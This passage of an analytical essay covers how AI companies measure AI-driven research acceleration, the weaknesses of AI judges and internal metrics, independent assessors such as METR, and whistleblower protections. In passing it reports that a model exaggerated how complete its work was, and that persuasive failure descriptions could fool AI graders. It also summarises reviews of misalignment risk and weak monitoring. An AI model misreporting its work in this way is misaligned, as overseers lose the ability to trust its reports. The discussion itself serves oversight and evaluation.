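CoBench, Anthropic's test based on past engineering problems, relies less on opinion than most of this evidence. A second model grades the tested model's diagnosis of each problem by comparing it with the cause that engineers found. But people at Anthropic chose the problems and estimated that a model would need to score 85% to replace its research staff. Someone had also already noticed each problem and decided to solve it, so CoBench doesn't test whether a model can choose what to work on. A high score therefore wouldn't prove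 that the model could replace researchers.

The choice of problems can change the scores considerably. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably. Suppose these were 400 of an original 1,000. The best internal model solved 62.8% of the remaining problems, so if it also solved all 400 easier ones, it would have scored about 78% on the original set. Removing those problems should also have put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, yet thezvi quotes a score for it 4.5 points higher than for the newer Mythos 5, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences on this test.

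OpenAI mainly measures how much its staff use AI agents. In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month, "according to our measurements". It defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

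OpenAI set this goal, measured the result and announced that it had succeeded on time. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. This seems to matter, because in OpenAI's own data, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A strict manager might say the intern wasn't ready, while another might point out that real interns need help too. Anthropic's question about replacing a junior colleague had the same weakness.

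OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the result is useful. A researcher who runs four agents on the same problem for eight hours and discards three of the answers has still used four agent-workdays.

In its methods appendix, OpenAI defines "researcher" as anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its usage figures cover most but not all coding agents. OpenAI concedes that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, and that success rates could be more useful but are hard to validate. It doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to rise as fast as these figures.

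One of OpenAI's less prominent measures, the number of requests for technical help in one of its main internal support channels, may be among the most informative. Researchers have been posting fewer requests, and one team has stopped holding office hours because attendance fell. Staff had little reason to distort this figure because nobody was trying to hit a target for it. However, it covers only troubleshooting, which is a small part of research.

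### When another AI grades the work

Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI to judge whether their agents succeed at real tasks. According to Anthropic's Claude-based judge, the success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Success rates measured by OpenAI's classifier also generally rose between January and July.

An AI judge has no financial stake in the company, but it can still be wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks, and the judge approves 95% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The reported success rate is then 57% + 8% = 65%. If a new model succeeds just as often but describes its failures more persuasively, so that the judge approves 40% of them, the reported rate rises to 73% with no real improvement. This concern is realistic because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 often exaggerated how complete its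 work was.

Anthropic's judge counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly finished the job without needing corrections. This rule is sensible while engineers check the work closely, but if they start to trust Claude and check less, they will make fewer corrections, and some failures will look like successes.

The companies also decide which sessions to leave out. OpenAI excludes those with an uncertain outcome. If 50 of 100 sessions succeed, 20 fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 71%, but the true rate could be from 50% to 80%.

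Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. As a useful check on this judge, Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't simply favor AI. The large gap also shows that 64% isn't an estimate of how often Claude has better judgment than a researcher in general.

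People could check the AI judges more directly by grading a random sample of sessions without knowing which model did the work. If a company published how often these human graders disagreed with the AI judge, and in which direction, outsiders could correct the company's reported success rates.

### When staff have to reach a target

Employees have more reason to influence a count once their employer sets a target for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that developers weren't just submitting broken code.

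But the number of pull requests can double without the firm getting twice as much done. A developer can split one change into two, or make small improvements that nobody would have bothered with before. Neither would raise the share of changes that the firm has to reverse. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, so its eightfold figure is less prone to this kind of inflation, though its engineers may still know that their employer publishes the number.

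A large increase in code can also produce a much smaller increase in software, even when nobody is inflating anything. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used GitHub data and records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who did not. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. But projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not increase.

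| Measure | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

A company could therefore truthfully report an increase of 180% or 30% for the same developers, depending on its audience.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a standard formula that gives both equal weight, doubling AI's effort while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%, and multiplying AI's effort by ten raises it by only 26%.

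These developers were not necessarily doing AI research, where a program that nobody else uses can still produce an important result. The comparison also wasn't randomized. Developers may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy project, and the tool would then get credit for some of the extra work.

### Randomized trials inside the company

A randomized trial like METR's would spare staff from having to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

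Large companies have already run such trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three of them, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave randomly selected developers an early assistant that suggested code completions. Those developers completed 26% more tasks, but even with 4,867 people in the three trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

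An AI company could get a clearer result by randomizing tasks instead of people, especially if AI helps its staff as much as they believe. Suppose 20 researchers each list ten tasks, and the company randomly chooses half of the 200 for them to do without AI. If the times for similar tasks typically vary by a factor of two or three, the estimate of uplift would probably be within about a third of the truth. That would be precise enough to distinguish Redwood's guess of about 1.5-fold uplift from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported.

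The trial would cost more if AI were more useful. Suppose each task takes one day with AI. The 100 tasks without AI would take an extra 50 days with an uplift of 1.5, and an extra 300 days with an uplift of four. If a researcher's time costs $4,000 a day, the extra days would cost $200,000 in the first case and $1.2 million in the second. Anthropic or OpenAI could easily afford either, but might be more reluctant to delay 20 researchers' projects. Chan and colleagues also point out that it takes work to design comparable tasks and set rules for how people may use AI.

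A less disruptive experiment would be to give a new model to a random half of the teams a month before everyone else. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the company would learn how much the new model improved on the old one. It wouldn't learn the total uplift from AI, however, and the result would be imprecise with only a few dozen teams. The teams without the new model might also benefit from tools that the others had built with it.

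Neither kind of trial would directly measure the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power.

Self-interest could affect a trial too, because participants know when they are using AI. A researcher who wants AI to look useful can work slowly on the tasks without it, and one who fears for their job can work slowly on the tasks with it, as factory workers on piece rates once slowed down to protect their pay. The company could limit this by settling the list of tasks before randomly choosing which ones allow AI, paying a bonus for finishing any task quickly, and having someone check the quality of the work without knowing whether AI was used.

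## Who should do the measuring?

At an AI company, employees currently design the trials, count the code and decide which results to publish, and most of these employees own shares in the company. The company could instead give this work to a protected internal team, to outside assessors or to a government. Evidence from other fields suggests that measurers are more honest when the organization they measure can't choose or pay them, and when someone else repeats some of their measurements.

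### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An outside auditor measures the plant's air and water pollution and reports the readings to the state regulator. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

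Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
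- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a sample of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Auditors under the usual system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

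The plants assigned to the new system then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator rarely punished other plants. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

Because the researchers made all the changes together, we can't tell how much each one contributed. The new fee was also higher than plants usually paid, so auditors could better afford to do the work properly.

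Repeating the measurements would be harder at an AI company. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney, but an estimate of uplift can't be checked that way. A second assessor could still recalculate Claude's share of the code or grade a sample of the same agent sessions without seeing the first grades. Random assignment and central payment don't depend on what the auditor measures, so AI companies could adopt both.

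### The Pentagon's cost estimators

Like a railway promoter, a military service that wants a new weapon is tempted to underestimate its cost. The US Defense Department has had independent cost estimators on its own staff since 1972, and Congress later required independent estimates for major weapons.

Congress strengthened the group in 2009 with the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had just reported that the costs of 96 major weapons programs had grown by a combined $296 billion. The act placed the estimators in a new office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, whose director the Senate must confirm.

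The office prepares or approves an independent estimate before a major program passes its main decision points. It has a legal right to the department's data. The director can advise the defense secretary directly, without anyone's approval, and reports to Congress every year. Most of the staff are civil servants whose pay doesn't depend on whether a program goes ahead. However, the official who decides on a program can choose a different estimate.

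The estimators' record is better than the program offices', but not especially good. The GAO found in 2008 that their figures were generally closer to the eventual cost than the services' own, though still often too low. Their warnings can lead to changes in a program, but the department may not act on them at first. In 2008 a team of independent estimators warned that the F-35 fighter would be later and more expensive than its managers expected, and the department largely kept to its plan. The team repeated the warning in 2009, and early in 2010 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, restructured the program and replaced the general in charge.

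The estimators also made enemies, and in 2023 the House Armed Services Committee proposed abolishing their office. The office survived, but a company's board could close an internal team far more easily than Congress could close the office.

### What an AI company's own team would need

An AI company could copy most of these protections. An independent measurement team would need at least the following:

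- **Pay that doesn't depend on the result.** Members would receive cash, and bonuses only for accuracy, such as agreement with a second team's count.
- **A reporting line outside research.** The head would report to the board, or at Anthropic to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Only that body could dismiss the head or cut the budget, and it would have to give outside assessors its reasons.
- **Access to logs and people.** The team would see computing use, code records, agent sessions and raw survey answers without asking the research managers for each one.
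- **A right to publish or escalate.** It would announce its methods in advance and publish results on fixed dates. If the company removed something for security reasons, the team could say so and take an objection to the board.

With fixed publication dates, a company could not publish only when the results were favorable. Announcing the methods in advance would let outsiders see if a planned measurement was never published, a problem that also occurs in drug trials.

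No AI company appears to have announced a team that meets all these conditions. Anthropic probably comes closest. It has a team that tracks AI R&D and another, called Alignment Stress-Testing, that reviews the company's risk assessments. In March, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had shared a draft of Alignment Stress-Testing's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage risk report. METR used the same draft again in its May review of the February risk report. An internal review team whose work outsiders can read is a real safeguard, but its members are still Anthropic employees, and nothing public suggests that they give up their equity.

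In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists independence among the things an outside evaluator needs, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Almost none of Anthropic's own staff could meet that standard. American rules for financial auditors similarly bar people on an audit team, and their immediate families, from owning shares in the client.

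Selling the shares would solve this, but the limits on sales after Anthropic's listing make that slow. An employee who started with $10 million in shares and sold as many as allowed would still have $5.5 million left, at the listing price, after the company reports its 2026 earnings. A finding that moved the share price by 5% would then change the value of those remaining shares by $275,000.

A company could avoid the delay by hiring newcomers and paying them only in cash. Ten people at $1.5 million each would cost $15 million a year, which is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion. The newcomers would know less about the company's research, though, and would need help from colleagues who own shares. Those colleagues can reasonably collect and explain data, but they shouldn't choose the methods or have the final say on the finding.

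Removing equity wouldn't remove all bias. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents' private valuations favored their own side no matter how the experimenters paid them. A salaried employee who measures automation and spends every day with the research staff may come to see things as they do, which is the main reason to have outsiders measure it as well.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

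An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with employee-like access inside a company. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving six people from METR this access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR's staff get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

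Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better than those of the previous spring, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A company could therefore block a finding that depended on such information.

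METR had already been working inside Anthropic since August, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A host company can still control much of such an assessment. Brinsa writes that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence. METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment.

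For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the terms it announced in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to speed up their own work. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

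Even with those limits, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic had. Anthropic's public August risk report put AI's effect on its research below twofold, but in the private version the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

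METR had a similar experience with a different part of the August report. On October 20, it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment (the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

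In both reviews, unpublished evidence was less reassuring than what Anthropic had published. Anthropic may have had innocent reasons for withholding it, since details of a weakness in monitoring could help an attacker. Still, we would expect a company's self-interest to affect what it chooses to publish, and surveying employees more carefully wouldn't have revealed that.

### OpenAI, the White House and Congress

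OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. Those tests can show what a model can do but reveal little about how much the company relies on it. In November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to act as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

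Delays are a bigger problem for this subject than for most. If a company's models are improving at twice their old pace, a three-month delay covers what used to be six months of progress. By the time the public reads an assessment, the company might already have moved on to a much stronger model.

Other companies will soon have outside auditors too. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them, and to form internal safety teams, by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline.

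If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the accord will repeat the system that failed in Gujarat. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from an AI company, and reporting an unwelcome finding would raise its chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. The report would cost the firm an expected $2 million in the next year alone, and requiring companies to have an auditor does not remove that incentive to stay silent.

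Government evaluators don't need AI companies' money. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading models and publishes results, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. But testing a finished model doesn't measure how a company does its research. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* also criticized the American system in April, when the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation was about to get a new director. Politicians can replace a government evaluator's leaders or cut its budget, and they may want a particular answer about how fast American companies are moving.

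The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The act is the closest of these proposals to bank supervision, because a company couldn't cancel an evaluator's access at will.

| Measurer | Who pays | Who can end the work | What they can see | What they may publish |
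|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal measurement team, as described above | The company, in cash | The board or a trust | Logs, raw survey answers and staff | Results on fixed dates, with disclosed redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, though Anthropic supplies free AI use | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Its own conclusions, with some redactions |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Probably the company | Probably the company | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
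| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act draft | Taxpayers | The government | Depends on the final law, but from inside the company | Depends on the final law |
| Pentagon cost estimators | Taxpayers | The president, for the director; Congress, for the office | The department's program data | An annual report to Congress |

### Can an assessor stay independent of its host?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR can't be one. Gyges points out that METR itself disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. Some of its funding came through a RAND program paid for by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Above all,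 Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, unlike a bank dealing with its regulator.

The last objection is the most serious. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its conduct so far is somewhat reassuring. It has repeatedly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, starting with its May review of the February risk report, and it disclosed both the redactions and the canceled check. But readers can't see any criticism that METR may have withheld to avoid a dispute.

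The money looks less worrying. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it could probably pay for its own use of AI models if it had to. Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small, but a shortage of staff isn't obviously its main weakness. Six people at a company of 5,300 is one for roughly every 880 employees. In 2012 the main regulator of JPMorgan Chase's national bank had about 65 examiners on site at a company with around 260,000 employees, or one for every 4,000, though banks have many branch workers who need little supervision.

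Those 65 examiners also show that being on site isn't enough. JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades by a unit of its London office. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about that unit out of its regular reports to the regulator, and that the examiners had been slow to ask for it. An embedded assessor who depends on staff to point out the interesting evidence could miss some of it in the same way.

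Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, and there is a good deal of research on whether bank supervision works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used the fact that a bank among the largest in its Federal Reserve district gets more attention from supervisors than a similar bank of the same size in a district with bigger ones. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans, and their profits weren't lower. All three researchers worked for the New York Fed, which supervises banks, but other people can criticize their data and method, which they couldn't do with a private judgment.

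Sympathy with the host is also a danger. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who were too deferential to banks, and quoted one employee as having seen "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job. This evidence came from interviews, so it can't show how common the problem was.

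*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) has better evidence that the choice of supervisor matters. State and federal regulators take turns examining many American banks, on a timetable that neither the banks nor the regulators choose. Federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. States with more lenient regulators also had more bank failures. The study found no sign that the state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. They seem to have cared more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

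The prospect of a future job is a larger temptation at AI companies. METR's researchers earn nonprofit salaries and now work beside people whose shares are worth millions. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had discussed a role there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, in line with its policy of reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest. Banning researchers from joining a company for a year or two after studying it would be a stronger safeguard, but METR might then struggle to hire people.

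Hoping for a job may not make an assessor lenient. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. That doesn't fit the idea that banks reward lenient regulators with jobs. Banks may instead want people who understand strict rules.

An assessor can also have a reason to exaggerate. METR raised its money partly to track AI that improves itself, and donors may give more if such AI seems close. Many people who choose this work already believe that AI is dangerous. But METR also ran the trial that found AI slowing programmers down, and it has agreed more than once with Anthropic's low estimates of current risk. METR wants to keep its access, which conflicts with its wish to sound a warning, and outsiders cannot tell which motive is stronger.

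### Checking the assessors

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because outsiders could then tell a rigorous assessor from one that is too friendly to its host. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, also thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies make few safety claims precise enough to verify. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is discussing an evaluator's role with Anthropic, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

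METR's November assessment fell well short of Cotra's ideal because of the redactions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and outsiders can't use the redacted evidence to narrow that range.

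Some secrecy is legitimate. A detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research could help its rivals do the same, which would work against the purpose of a safety review. Assessors can also be hacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

A second team could check the redacted evidence without publishing it. The two teams would work separately and publish their estimates on the same day. If one put the pace at 1.3 times the old rate and the other at 2.5, readers would see how much the estimates depended on judgment. If the teams agreed, the result would be harder to blame on one team's friendships or fears. Krishna and Morgan's theory suggests choosing teams with opposite leanings, such as an internal team that tends to trust the company and an outside one that worries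 about AI.

The Gujarat system could supply both teams. The six companies in the accord might each pay $20 million a year into a pool, and a body that none of them controls would assign assessors at random from a qualified list. At $1 million a year per assessor, including costs, the $120 million would pay for 120 people. If 20 of them only repeated other teams' measurements, about 17 would remain for each company, nearly three times as many as METR has at Anthropic. Assessors would move on after two or three years, before they grew too close to their hosts.

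There may not yet be 120 people with the right skills, and rotation would give more of them access to several companies' secrets. A company that disliked its assessor could also leave a voluntary pool, so the law would probably have to require participation. Gujarat's factories accepted auditors they hadn't chosen because the state required an audit and could shut the factories down.

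## What protects an employee who disagrees with the official assessment?

Outside assessors depend partly on employees willing to tell them the company's estimate is wrong. An employee who speaks up has some legal protection if the company lied or broke its own safety rules, but very little if it honestly misjudged how far automation had gone. Companies could provide most of the missing protection themselves, though some ways of doing so would invite abuse.

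### What dissent can cost

The largest risk for many employees is losing shares that haven't vested. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in unvested shares, and openly disputing a finding raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points. Her expected loss is $150,000, and her only gain from speaking up is the chance of correcting the finding.

Confidentiality terms also make it hard for her to persuade anyone outside the company. She may be free to say that she disagrees, but her reasons probably involve confidential details about unreleased models or the company's use of computing power. The public would then have to weigh her unexplained opinion against a long official report.

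An employee who disagrees could leave, and California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Skilled researchers are in such demand that most would find another job. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, many of their researchers know each other, and a reputation for publicizing internal disputes might put some employers off.

The employee's disagreement is also a matter of judgment. An accountant who finds fake invoices can show them to an investigator, but an engineer who thinks AI has made progress 2.3 times as fast, when the company says 1.7, may have the same evidence as her colleagues and interpret it differently. She may also be wrong, as the five Anthropic employees who first said that Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior colleague probably were. Protection that covered only people who turned out to be right wouldn't help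 her much, because she can't know in advance whether she is.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by them and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

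The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking any law. They asked companies to stop banning criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organization. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

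These changes mainly helped people who had already left. An employee who loses her job usually still forfeits her unvested shares, and it can be hard to tell why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may become more cautious either way.

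Some people dissent by resigning. According to sources quoted in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an Anthropic researcher's resignation largely motivated an AI safety bill that senators were negotiating in September 2026. Resigning can evidently get lawmakers' attention, but it also means the company's next staff survey will include one fewer skeptic.

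### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Research on fraud gives some idea of what makes insiders speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with exposing about 17% of the cases, auditors 10%, and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, 7%.

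Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. Health care companies receive a lot of public money, and under the False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Without a reward, employees mostly stood to lose by speaking up. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

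The comparison doesn't prove that rewards caused the difference, because fraud may be easier for staff to notice in medical billing than elsewhere. The study also includes only frauds that came to light, so it would miss an employee who persuaded her manager to fix a problem quietly. The 82% therefore probably overstates the risk of raising a concern inside a company.

Shares and options give employees a financial reason to stay quiet. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies accused of misreporting their finances granted ordinary employees more stock options during the misreporting than similar companies did, and more than they did in other years. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations.

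Options can be a stronger deterrent than shares because they lose a larger fraction of their value when the share price falls. An option to buy a $25 share for $20 would pay $5 today. A scandal that cut the share price by 20% would eliminate that gain, while a shareholder would lose only 20%. Anthropic's options let employees buy shares at such a low price that the same fall would reduce the options' value by only about 21%.

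Call and colleagues couldn't assign options at random, so their results may have other explanations. A company whose share price is rising fast may grant many options and also have confident employees who don't suspect anything. Technology companies pay staff in equity for ordinary reasons, and there is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI does so to keep people quiet. The study still suggests that widespread employee ownership could discourage dissent even if nobody intends it to.

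### Would the law protect an honest disagreement?

Suppose a company reports that AI has multiplied its pace of progress by 1.7, below its threshold of 2. Dana, an engineer there, thinks the true figure is 2.3. She doesn't accuse anyone of lying or expect an imminent disaster.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering Dana. It lets employees who are responsible for managing the most serious risks report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful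 human oversight, or evades control. Faster research could make such incidents more likely, but it isn't on the list. Dana also may not be among the employees this part of the law covers.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself. The law prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its own safety framework. Anthropic's framework for California includes its AI R&D threshold, so a misleading claim to be below the threshold could break the law. But the prohibition exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A California Assembly analysis lists that exemption and the removal of protection for contractors among the changes to the bill.

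SB 53 probably doesn't protect Dana, since she thinks her colleagues made an honest and reasonable mistake. It might protect her if she learned that the company had calculated three estimates, 1.7, 2.2 and 2.4, and had published only the lowest without explanation. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, but she wouldn't have to be right.

The anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires has a similar gap. A covered employee can use the channel in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. LawAI points out that she could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under that section if the company punished her. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages. ARI notes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*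 (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely partly on whistleblowers' tips, so retaliation could seriously weaken the law.

Securities law may help Dana more if her employer is publicly traded, as Anthropic now is. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. The Dodd-Frank Act offers people who give the SEC original information 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. So an employee who thinks the company exaggerates automation to investors may have a better chance of a reward than one who thinks it understates automation to a safety regulator.

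But securities law also gives honest opinions some protection. In the *Omnicare* case of 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a company's share-offering documents isn't false just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. The court said a company wouldn't necessarily have to disclose that one junior lawyer doubted a practice was legal when six senior colleagues approved it. Dana could easily be in the junior lawyer's position.

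New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, won't protect an employee who disagrees with the official assessment. The original version had a section protecting employees who reported safety concerns, but the law firm Cooley reports in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that lawmakers removed it in March. Workers in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law.

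The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, could offer broader protection if Congress passed it. It covers failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger". An employee who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay. The bill doesn't mention unvested shares, although a court might include them in her damages. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Legisletter's page on the bill, *S. 1792*, showed no further action by June 2026. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons then proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment as pending in August, and it does not appear to have become law since.

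| Law | Status in December 2026 | Covers contractors? | What Dana would have to reasonably believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | The company broke the law, for example with a misleading statement; covered safety staff can also report catastrophic risks |
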